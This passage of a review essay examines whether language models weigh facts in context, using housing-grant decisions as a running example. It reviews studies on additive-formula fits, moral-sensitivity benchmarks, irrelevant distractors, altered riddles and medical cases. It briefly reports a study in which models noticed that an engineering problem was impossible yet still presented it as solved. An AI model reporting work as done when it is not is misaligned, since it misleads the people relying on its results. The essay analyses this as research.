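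An intervention suggests that the formula was nevertheless the better guide to which attribute decided the choice. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model and the formula disagreed about the deciding attribute, and made the options equal on one attribute at a time. The choice changed 59.6% of the time when they equalized the formula's attribute, and 30.6% of the time when they equalized the one the model had named. An office that wants to know which fact decided an application would therefore learn more by changing facts in the file and rerunning the model than by asking the model.

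Freedman and Toni also tested for interactions, using a table with a separate entry for each pattern of differences between the options. It predicted 80.6% of choices, almost the same as the additive formula. This is limited evidence for addition, because there were 464 possible patterns involving a trade-off and only 400 problems to learn from, so the table often had to rely on an additive formula itself. The table also recorded only differences, so it treated medium versus low safety the same as high versus medium, and could not fully represent a rule such as "never choose a drug with low safety".

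### People who only seem to add

Additive formulas fit human judgements well too. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which non-additive patterns usually explained only a small part of the variance. One exception is Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, which found that two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors relied substantially on combinations of them. Still, because a good additive fit is common among people, it can't establish that a language model decides more mechanically than they do.

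It also does not establish that anyone is adding up weighted attributes. Keswani and colleagues gave all twenty of their participants the same difficult choice between two kidney patients. Patient A had a dependant and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain twenty. Twelve people chose A. One participant decided by the years gained. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and went by time on the waiting list. A third chose A because ten years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult. The profile did not give the dependant's age, so this participant had imagined it, and the imagined age determined how much the ten years mattered.

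Another participant looked first at years of life and considered dependants only if the years were close. An additive formula can reproduce this kind of ranking perfectly. Suppose there are three yes-or-no attributes with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third. The formula therefore gives the same choices as a person who compares patients on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if there is a tie. An experimenter who had only the choices would find that an additive formula fits them perfectly, even though the person never added the attributes together.

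### Bail decisions and the cases left out

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. A magistrate could release a defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, which asks up to five questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the decisions. These trees are simple, but they aren't weighted sums, because the answer to one question determines which question comes next, and so the effect of one attribute can depend on another.

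Before fitting these trees, Manchanda and colleagues removed the cases that no good tree for the magistrate could predict, about 18% of the total. This makes the magistrates look considerably more rule-like. For the magistrate they call Judge 4, the best tree matched 66% of decisions before the removal, and a tree matched 92% of the remaining decisions afterwards.

The researchers read a sample of 100 removed cases and attributed all of them to noise, meaning errors or gaps in the data. Some did have mistakes on the forms. But one defendant had explained that he missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. His case is very similar to that of the housing applicant who missed appointments because of a hospital stay. The database recorded two other cases as the same kind of offence, assault on a family member. The man who had slammed a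 car door on a woman's ankle received a personal bond, but the man who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child did not.

Manchanda and colleagues disclose that they removed such cases, which is reasonable for learning how magistrates use the recorded facts. But these cases are the most informative in the dataset about whether magistrates consider details that nobody listed. The experiments on language models have no such cases, because an invented profile contains only the attributes the experimenter chose. A model therefore has no chance to respond to a good explanation for missing court. If a weighted sum predicts the model's decisions, that may be due as much to the profiles as to the model.

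### A test with tables and narratives

A stronger test would give a model the same facts both as a table and as a full narrative. For a housing office, an experimenter could take every combination of a few facts, including missed appointments and a hospital stay, and present each combination as one table and several narratives by different writers. Independent readers would list the facts in each narrative to check that the writer had not omitted or added any. The model would score every version many times, and the experimenter would calculate the interaction separately for the tables and the narratives, as in the two-by-two test. An interaction near zero in the tables and near 3 in the narratives would mean that the model can interpret these facts in light of each other but doesn't do so when they are presented in a table.

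The experimenter would then add details that were not on the original list, some that should matter and some that should not, to a notes row in the table and to the body of the narrative. The table below shows the expected scores from three kinds of decision-maker for an applicant who has a child and has missed appointments.

| Added to the file | Fixed weights | Formula with interaction | Contextual reader |
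|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay during the appointments | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hospital stay that began a week after them | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Appointment letters sent to an old address | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Appointment letters printed on blue paper | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The second row distinguishes a model whose score depends on whether the excuse is valid from a formula that counts any hospital stay as an excuse. The last row tests for a model that raises the score for any extra detail about the letters. With only the first and third rows, an experimenter would mistake such a model for one that checks the excuse.

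No published study seems to have run this whole test. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) covers part of the first stage by presenting the same data in different layouts. Compared with the original request, presenting the data as a table in Markdown, a simple text format, changed 17% of GPT-6 Luna's classifications, 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 16% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and the percentages include invalid answers. The layout closest to a narrative was a series of sentences that each stated the value of one column, so it contained no story connecting the facts.

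*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) does use continuous prose, and it points to a difficulty with the narrative half of the test. It rewrote complaints in the styles of different kinds of people while keeping the content nearly the same. GPT-4o-mini chose slightly different remedies depending on the education the style suggested. Delivery, which includes vocabulary, grammar and politeness, accounted for about seven times as much of this gap as content did. If one writer produced all the hospital narratives and another the rest, an experimenter could easily mistake a difference in grammar for an effect of the hospital stay. To prevent this, each writer would have to write up every combination of facts.

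## Whether models find the facts that matter in an untidy account

A caseworker has to notice that a letter was lost before deciding how much that should count. In a real housing file, the note about the applicant's old address might sit between a gas bill and a complaint about a neighbour's dog. Researchers use the term "moral sensitivity" for the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts of a situation. Most ethics tests for language models hardly measure this ability, because the test writers have already picked out the facts.

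### How a vignette does the hardest work

Researchers usually test models on vignettes, which are short written scenarios. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists five reasons the relevant facts in a vignette are easy to find. The writer includes only details whose moral importance is unmistakable, describes them in loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and frames the story as a dilemma that ends in a question. The writer also leaves out irrelevant details that might distract the reader, such as the weather. Finally, readers expect a short text to mention only what is relevant, so they treat every detail in it as important.

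A housing vignette might read: "An applicant missed three appointments because he was in hospital. Would it be unfair to refuse him a grant?" The word "because" connects the absences to the hospital stay, and "unfair" identifies the moral issue. Someone reading the actual file would have to think to compare the dates on a discharge letter with the appointment dates.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that tested the ethics of language models between 2020 and 2025. Only one gave a model a raw stream of information and left it to extract the relevant details. They write that packaged cases do "99% of the work" for the model, a figure of speech rather than a measurement. A third of the papers examined how models weigh relevant facts, though some of these only varied a scenario and recorded the verdict. Three tested whether a model could tell when it needed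 more information.

### Six models compared with laypeople and philosophers

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see what happens without this help. Each respondent, human or model, read a scenario and completed five tasks:

- list the morally relevant features
- give each feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100
- explain why each feature matters
- reach an overall judgement
- say what further information would help

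People recruited online then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each of the five skills. The researchers converted these choices into a skill score, β, using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the formula Mao and Zhao used for choices between immigrants. The researchers set the laypeople's β to 0, so a model with a positive β would win more than half of its comparisons with the laypeople's answers.

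The first experiment used 12 vignettes from four published collections, six models and 590 assessors. No model did clearly worse than the laypeople on any skill. Four models did better at identifying relevant features, three at weighting them and four at working out what further information was needed. Only GPT-4o did better at giving reasons, and only Llama 3.3 at reaching a clear conclusion.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 30 unpublished stories without morally loaded language and with the relevant facts surrounded by irrelevant ones. An expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. The researchers also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 assessors. The table shows the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to a layperson's, based on the scores for identifying relevant features. A dash means no clear difference.

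| Model | Published vignettes | New, untidy scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than laypeople at weighting the features, with chances of 42% and 46%. None of the models differed clearly from laypeople in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini was better than laypeople at identifying missing information. The weakness was therefore in finding and weighing the facts, as one would expect if the facts in the published vignettes had already been picked out and weighed.

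The drops are moderate, and irrelevant detail may not explain all of them. The new scenarios were also unpublished, so a model could not have seen them in training, but it might have recalled a published vignette. The human answers were different too, and stronger than typical ones. In the first experiment, the researchers chose the best of about five lay answers to each vignette but always used a model's first answer. GPT-4o, which did comparatively well in the second experiment, had also rewritten the scenarios.

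It is also unclear how well the assessors could recognise a good answer. The philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five skills. Ordinary people may be good at finding what matters in a story about other people. Or lay assessors may prefer a clear, natural answer to a more perceptive one, in which case a model could lose partly because of its style. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the assessors. Scoring the answers against facts planted in each story would have helped separate the two explanations.

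### Irrelevant stories and moral decisions

A model that lists the right facts might still let the wrong ones affect its decision. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They drew on psychological experiments suggesting that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They assembled 60 distractors, half very short stories and half pictures, split equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They excluded extreme events such as a death in the family, which could reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties.

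Researchers put a distractor before each moral question and measured how much it changed the probability of each answer. When the question was a dilemma with no clear answer, distractor stories shifted the probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. When the model had to call an everyday action good, acceptable or wrong, the average shift ranged from 6 to 48 points.

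Some of the questions had a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action by an average of 30 points. Most of that drop came from adding any story at all, since unpleasant stories did not lower the probability by more than about 9 points compared with neutral ones in any model. Unpleasantness had a larger effect when Gemma 3 4B judged everyday actions, where unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 53 points compared with neutral ones.

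Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering did not help much either. In one case, its reasoning included speculation that a story about an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. The question was about what to do, although the speculation may be sensible as a prediction of what the user would do.

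Three of the four main models were very small, and the effects were weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1, which is now old. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how strongly a distractor would affect a leading model today, but they do show that irrelevant material can sway a model. Shaw and colleagues suggest cutting prompts down to the core facts. In a housing office, whoever cut the prompt would then have the hardest part of the job, deciding which facts matter, and might remove the note about the old address along with the gas bill.

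### A thousand cases with noise added

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more hopeful result than *Discerning What Matters*. Four of its five authors also worked on the earlier paper. It introduces MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, in settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

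A model lists the morally relevant features of the original case, then does the same after the researchers have added noise. If the noise is irrelevant, the two lists should have the same content, so nobody has to decide which facts matter in each case. The researchers used three kinds of noise: the short emotional stories from Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant details within the case, and an unrelated chat before it. Two experts checked 30 of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

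The researchers compared the lists using embeddings, which Case Law Grounding also used to find similar cases. For each feature in one list, they found the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the results:

S = (1/n) × Σ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here n is the number of features in the first list, aᵢ is the embedding of one of them, and bⱼ is the embedding of a feature in the second list. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers also ran the comparison from the second list to the first.

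The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise changed the number of features listed for most combinations of model and noise type. The content of the lists changed much less, with average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86. For comparison, the researchers measured the similarity between each model's lists for unrelated cases, which they call the floor. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, and every model was at least 0.16 above its own floor. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the floor or below it under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least a severe failure.

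### Why the later result is more hopeful

Newer models may be better at this. No model appears in both studies, and the eight in MORPH-1K are much more recent than the six from 2025. But the studies also measure different things. The 2025 experiments compared a model's answer with a person's, while MORPH-1K compares a model's answer with its own answer to a cleaner version of the case. A model could therefore be consistent in MORPH-1K by giving the same mediocre list both times.

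Kilov, Guyot and colleagues changed the method partly because human comparisons are expensive, which makes it hard to test more than a few cases, and because online participants increasingly use AI to write their answers. They cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online platforms may be compromised. Using another language model as the judge would be circular, because the judge would need the ability that the test is meant to measure. They therefore rely on earlier evidence that models do well on clean cases and test only whether noise makes them do worse.

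That is a reasonable way to test many cases, but MORPH-1K also makes the relevant facts easier to find than the 2025 scenarios did. The researchers rejected any case with less moral than non-moral vocabulary, whereas in 2025 they had removed moral language. They also favoured the clearest examples of each moral concern. The newer result therefore shows that models can find clearly labelled facts among irrelevant ones. An old address on an appointment letter has no such label, and its importance depends on a date elsewhere in the file.

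### What a stable list can hide

Average similarity can also conceal the loss of a decisive fact. Suppose a model lists ten features of a housing application, one of which is that the hospital stay covered the dates of the missed appointments. After someone adds noise, the model lists the other nine and leaves this one out. If each of the nine has a similarity of 0.85 to its match, and the closest match for the missing fact is only 0.6, the score is:

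(9 × 0.85 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.825

With all ten facts present, the score would have been 0.85. Both scores are within the range of the eight models, although the applicant might get the grant in one case and not in the other. The score for the comparison in the opposite direction would not fall, because each of the nine remaining features still has its match. A mistake about the date could be even harder to detect, since "in hospital during the appointments" and "in hospital after the appointments" are likely to have similar embeddings.

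The researchers also asked for each list three times and merged the results. If a model mentions a fact half the time, the merged list has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of including it. An office that runs the model once would miss that fact half the time.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues themselves raise the further worry that a model could produce a stable list by giving the same generic considerations for every case. Their floor offers some protection, because such a model would also score highly on unrelated cases and the gap would disappear. The gaps were mostly between 0.20 and 0.25, so the lists must be at least partly specific to the case, though they could still be narrow. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real dilemmas and found that models often cited the same values as people but relied disproportionately on fewer of them.

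Even a complete list doesn't show that the model used the facts on it. A model might list the lost letters and still hold the missed appointments fully against the person. When Freedman and Toni asked models which attribute had decided a choice, the answers were often poor predictors of what would change the choice. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers they reviewed checked whether a model's verdict depended on the justification it gave. *Position* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers have mostly tested models' values and neglected whether models can work out what those values require in practice.

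MORPH-1K and the distractor study share some of the same emotional stories, but their results are hard to compare because MORPH-1K measures the lists models produce and the distractor study measures their decisions. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. An experimenter could check for this by collecting a list and a decision from the same model on the same cases, with and without noise.

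### Facts that ought to make a difference

A model that never changed its answer would be unaffected by irrelevant details, but it would also miss facts that should change the decision. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how models respond to changes that might reasonably matter. They started with dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. After manual review, the set had 302 dilemmas, 108 of them with all three variations.

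The researchers put every version to 22 models 60 times each, varying the wording and the order of the options. They measured the shift in the probability of breaking the rule:

Shift = P(break the rule, with the variation) − P(break the rule, original)

Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect, and closeness had the smallest. A model's reluctance to break rules in the original dilemmas did not predict how much it shifted, so an office could not assume that a strict model would shift less.

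These shifts are hard to interpret because Sauter and Schirmer, as they acknowledge, did not test irrelevant additions as a control. Shaw and colleagues did, using the same collection of ambiguous dilemmas, and their irrelevant stories moved the probabilities by 10 to 21 points. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because Shaw and colleagues averaged the size of each change regardless of direction, which gives larger numbers, and mostly used smaller models. Still, some of the shift that Sauter and Schirmer found could be a response to extra text rather than to its content. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to each dilemma would show how much.

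They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People shifted in the same direction as the models, but for them closeness mattered most.

| Variation | Average shift among people |
|---|---|
| Closeness | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Stated benefit | 8.3 points |

Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same ones as people did when context was added. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, but its shifts for closeness correlated with theirs at 0.28. An older model, OpenHermes 2.5, agreed on 35% of the originals, yet its shifts for vivid suffering correlated at 0.61. With 20 scenarios, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, and only three of the 18 correlations reported for the best-agreeing model from each provider exceed that level. The survey is good evidence that agreement on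 a plain case doesn't guarantee similar reactions to context, but it is too small to rank the models.

### Turning sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control these shifts from inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a technique called activation steering. As a network reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for an original dilemma and for its variation, and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those where the variation had made the model more likely to break the rule. The result, s, is a direction in the space of activations. They then added a multiple of it to the activations, h, while the model read new dilemmas:

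h′ = h + α × s

The researchers rescaled h′ to the original length of h and let the model continue. A positive α made the model shift more in response to the variations, while a negative α reduced the shift to zero and then reversed it. The intervention lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points.

The experiment does more than observe the model's answers, because it changes the computation and observes the effect. But the direction may not represent sensitivity to context. The researchers built it from cases where the model had moved towards breaking the rule, so it could just make rule-breaking more or less likely. The reversal suggests this, since removing the model's sensitivity should eliminate the shift, not reverse it. A good test would use variations that give a reason to keep the rule. If the direction controls sensitivity, a positive α should make the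 model keep the rule more often in those cases.

### How sensitive a model should be

Sauter and Schirmer describe three views of what developers should want:

- **Refusal:** the model declines to answer moral dilemmas.
- **Fixed rules:** the model follows the rule whatever the context, which makes its decisions consistent and transparent.
- **Human-like sensitivity:** the model weighs circumstances roughly as people do.

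They leave the choice open, though they suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Refusal makes sense for a chatbot but only postpones a housing decision, since someone still has to decide who gets the grant. Fixed rules would bring back the scoring sheet's problem with the hospital patient. Human-like sensitivity requires choosing which humans to copy, and people's reactions are not always a good standard for official decisions. Most people would do more for a relative than for a stranger, but it would be corrupt for a caseworker to do so. Vivid accounts of suffering are also hard to judge, because they can reflect either real need or skill at writing.

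The office therefore needs to set sensitivity separately for different facts, rather than use a single setting for "context". It should give strong weight to evidence that a grant would prevent an eviction, and none to a family connection with the caseworker.

### Varying relevant and irrelevant facts together

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes a way to test for this kind of selective response. It distinguishes performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from competence, which means giving them because of the considerations that matter. One obstacle to measuring competence is what it calls moral multidimensionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as the problem that moral competence depends on many interacting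 considerations, and that models also have to cope with morally irrelevant ones.

The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, explained the proposal to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The roadmap recommends writing test questions in which researchers can swap a range of relevant and irrelevant details like these in and out. It also recommends repeating the questions in different wordings and formats, because small changes in form can reverse a model's answer.

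This would combine the strengths of the distractor study and the context-sensitivity study. A model could not pass by reacting to every added sentence or by ignoring them all, because some details would be relevant and others irrelevant. Because considerations interact, researchers would also need to vary the details in combination, which Sauter and Schirmer did not do. The number of versions would grow quickly, since each extra detail doubles it.

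The harder problem is deciding which details are irrelevant. The day of the week makes no difference to a lie, but it could explain a missed housing appointment if the applicant has dialysis every Monday. So a researcher can't insert the same irrelevant details into every case. Someone has to read each case with the detail added and check that it doesn't matter, which takes the same sensitivity that the test is supposed to measure.

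## Whether models read the case or recall a familiar one

Suppose two caseworkers at a housing office know a precedent that excused a hospital patient's missed appointments. A new file also mentions missed appointments and a hospital stay, but the stay began after the last appointment. One caseworker compares the two cases, notices the dates and concludes that the precedent doesn't apply. The other recognises a familiar type of case and makes the grant without checking the dates. Both could say they had considered the precedent, and they would agree on most files, because most cases that look like a familiar one are like it.

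The first caseworker is reasoning from cases in the way that casuists recommend, while the second is giving a stock answer. Language models have learned from many discussions of famous dilemmas, so a good answer to one is weak evidence that a model has considered the details. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, which Freire and colleagues describe as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. One way to test this is to change a familiar case so that the usual answer no longer fits.

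### Famous dilemmas with one fact changed

*Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), by Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, tested models on altered versions of puzzles and well-known medical ethics cases. In one puzzle, the surgeon's dilemma from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother, which many people fail to consider. In the altered version, the surgeon is explicitly identified as the boy's father. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

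In the ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. When the researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. Mount Sinai's announcement gives no error rates for individual models, so these examples show that the mistake happens but not how often.

A hospital that followed this advice might take parents to court even though they had agreed to the treatment. A form with a box for consent would have prevented the mistake. The models had the whole story and still missed a fact that any sensible list would include, which suggests that reading the whole story is not always safer than checking a list.

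*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) warns against concluding from such mistakes that models can't reason. It compares the mistakes to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. In both cases, the question triggers a learned answer too quickly. The comparison is fair, but an office choosing between a caseworker and a model still needs to know how often each makes such mistakes.

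### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured the rates for riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the number of days is the whole explanation. The researchers made 30 such pairs and put each riddle to nine models ten times. They also gave six riddles to each of 100 people.

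| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model reproduced a riddle went with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. This is good evidence that recall contributes to the mistakes, but a model can evidently recall a riddle and still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of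 the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered ones.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorized answer to recall. People who knew all thirty riddles by heart might have done worse on the altered versions. The researchers also ran every model without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how the models would perform with it.

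A defender of the models could add that it is reasonable to look for a trick in a riddle, since riddles nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this one did. Their reply is stronger for decisions about people, because a stock answer is in effect a rule that works for most similar cases, and Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception is meant to protect the applicant whom such a rule doesn't fit.

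### Familiar symptoms and the wrong diagnosis

In psychology, the "Einstellung effect" is the way a familiar method can stop people from finding a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice medical questions written to provoke this effect in language models. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a possible brain bleed, but this patient has no brain, so a bleed there is impossible. Another involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. The model o1 answered that staff could measure the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists.

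Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions, while the four best models scored between 48% and 52%. These models are now old, and the physicians had trouble too. On 20 questions, most of the physicians were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and found that the models' answers were more consistent than their accuracy justified. So a housing office shouldn't take the same answer on every run as a sign that the model has read the file properly.

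Kim and colleagues tried to ensure that the questions required only basic medical knowledge. But they didn't pair the questions with ordinary versions for comparison, so a wrong answer might still come from ignorance or a misreading. They acknowledge that they haven't formally shown that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in each pair differ only in the facts that separate one diagnosis from its main rival. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the first version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis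 is a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. The paper's example model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which a model keeps the old diagnosis after the decisive fact has changed. It counts only pairs where the model got the first case right:

Trap rate = pairs with the old diagnosis both times / pairs with the first case right

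The last three columns of the table divide up those pairs. The middle column, "Kept the old diagnosis", is the trap rate, and the other two are derived from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | First case right | Found the new diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
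| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |

These are poor results, though the cases were hard. The researchers chose ones in which the correct diagnosis and its main alternative had started out almost equally probable. The altered cases could also contain real evidence for the old diagnosis, such as the family history of a collapsed lung. A careful doctor might test that patient for both conditions, but the benchmark counts only one answer as correct. Four physicians approved 96% of the 1,500 pairs they checked, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often doctors would keep the old diagnosis.

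GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the pairs, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis as correct. So models often failed to produce a diagnosis that they could recognise as right, which suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main problem.

Chen and colleagues also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they have learned the usual patterns better, but their data don't support this well. They found no clear relation between accuracy on the first cases and the trap rate. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, had the highest trap rate, 66%, but got only 45% of the first cases right.

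### Three ways to miss the decisive fact

Chen and colleagues sorted the mistakes by how the model treated the decisive fact in its written reasoning. The table gives each type's share of GPT-5's mistakes and an example of how it might look when a hospital stay began too late to explain an applicant's absences.

| Failure | Share of GPT-5's mistakes | Example in a housing file |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness: the reasoning never mentions the fact | 35% | It says nothing about when the stay began |
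| Underthinking: it mentions the fact but does little with it | 43% | It notes the date and excuses the absences anyway |
| Overthinking: it explains the fact away | 22% | It assumes that the applicant was already too ill to attend |

Explaining a fact away isn't always a mistake. The applicant may well have been ill before going into hospital. A good caseworker would consider that too, but would then look for evidence, such as a doctor's note from that week, or ask the applicant.

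GPT-5 did most of the sorting, and experts checked a sample. Since written reasoning can leave out a fact that affected the answer, a label of "blindness" shows only that the fact is missing from the text. The categories are still useful because each suggests a different remedy. A housing office could address blindness by having the model list the dates first, but this wouldn't help if the model lists the dates but doesn't use them.

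Chen and colleagues tried to address all three with ECR-Agent, a system built on Qwen3-32B. It lists the patient's facts separately from its first guesses, searches for evidence that distinguishes the possible diagnoses, and checks which expected signs are missing for each. It also retrieves similar past cases. The share of pairs with both diagnoses right rose from 11.9% to 24.2%. Most of this gain came from the first cases, where accuracy rose from 40% to 69%. Among pairs with the first case right, the share with the new diagnosis also right rose only from 29% to 35%. ECR-Agent had also learned from 853 cases from the same source, so even this improvement may come partly from those cases rather than from its more careful procedure.

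### Evidence from late 2026

The newest results concern other subjects, but they suggest the problem hasn't disappeared. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models flawed problems, each paired with a consistent version. On one flawed problem, Claude Fable 5.1 returned numbers that were correct only without one of the stated facts. On another, Claude Opus 4.8 returned numbers for a physical state that doesn't exist. As the title indicates, a model can notice the flaw and still report the problem as solved, which resembles underthinking.

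*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four prompts that people find easy. The models could solve nearly all of them given several attempts, but their answers were often inconsistent across attempts and small changes in the prompt. The failures were concentrated in basic visual perception, so they are weaker evidence about how models handle written files. Neither study gives a rate that a housing office could use.

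### Removing the familiar cases from training

A more direct test of whether a model depends on familiar cases is to train it without them. Hu, Tang and colleagues did this with arithmetic in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), mainly using GPT-2, which was already an old model. One task was to add two numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 possible sums. After training on a random 70% of them, GPT-2 got all the others right. The researchers then trained it on every sum except the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. It solved the missing sums near the edge of that block but failed on those in the middle, even though it had seen more than 95% of all the sums. If it had learned the rule of addition, it would not have needed nearby examples to solve them.

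Training the model to write out its working changed which sums it got wrong. It could then add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the missing block. The model seemed to have memorised individual steps instead of whole sums. Hu and colleagues had more success when they put the rules in the prompt and trained models to quote the relevant rule at each step. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 added twelve-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy.

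Hu and colleagues call the dependence on neighbours "case-based reasoning", but it is closer to what the second caseworker does than to a careful comparison of cases.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used examples for which a rule and a comparison give different predictions. Their design translates easily into housing decisions:

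| Child | Hospital stay | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Grant |
| Yes | No | Grant |
| No | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | ? |

The simplest rule that fits the first three decisions is to give a grant to anyone with a child, so a model that follows this rule should refuse the fourth applicant, who has no child. A model that compares applicants by shared features should choose each outcome about half the time, because the fourth applicant shares as many features with the first applicant as with the third.

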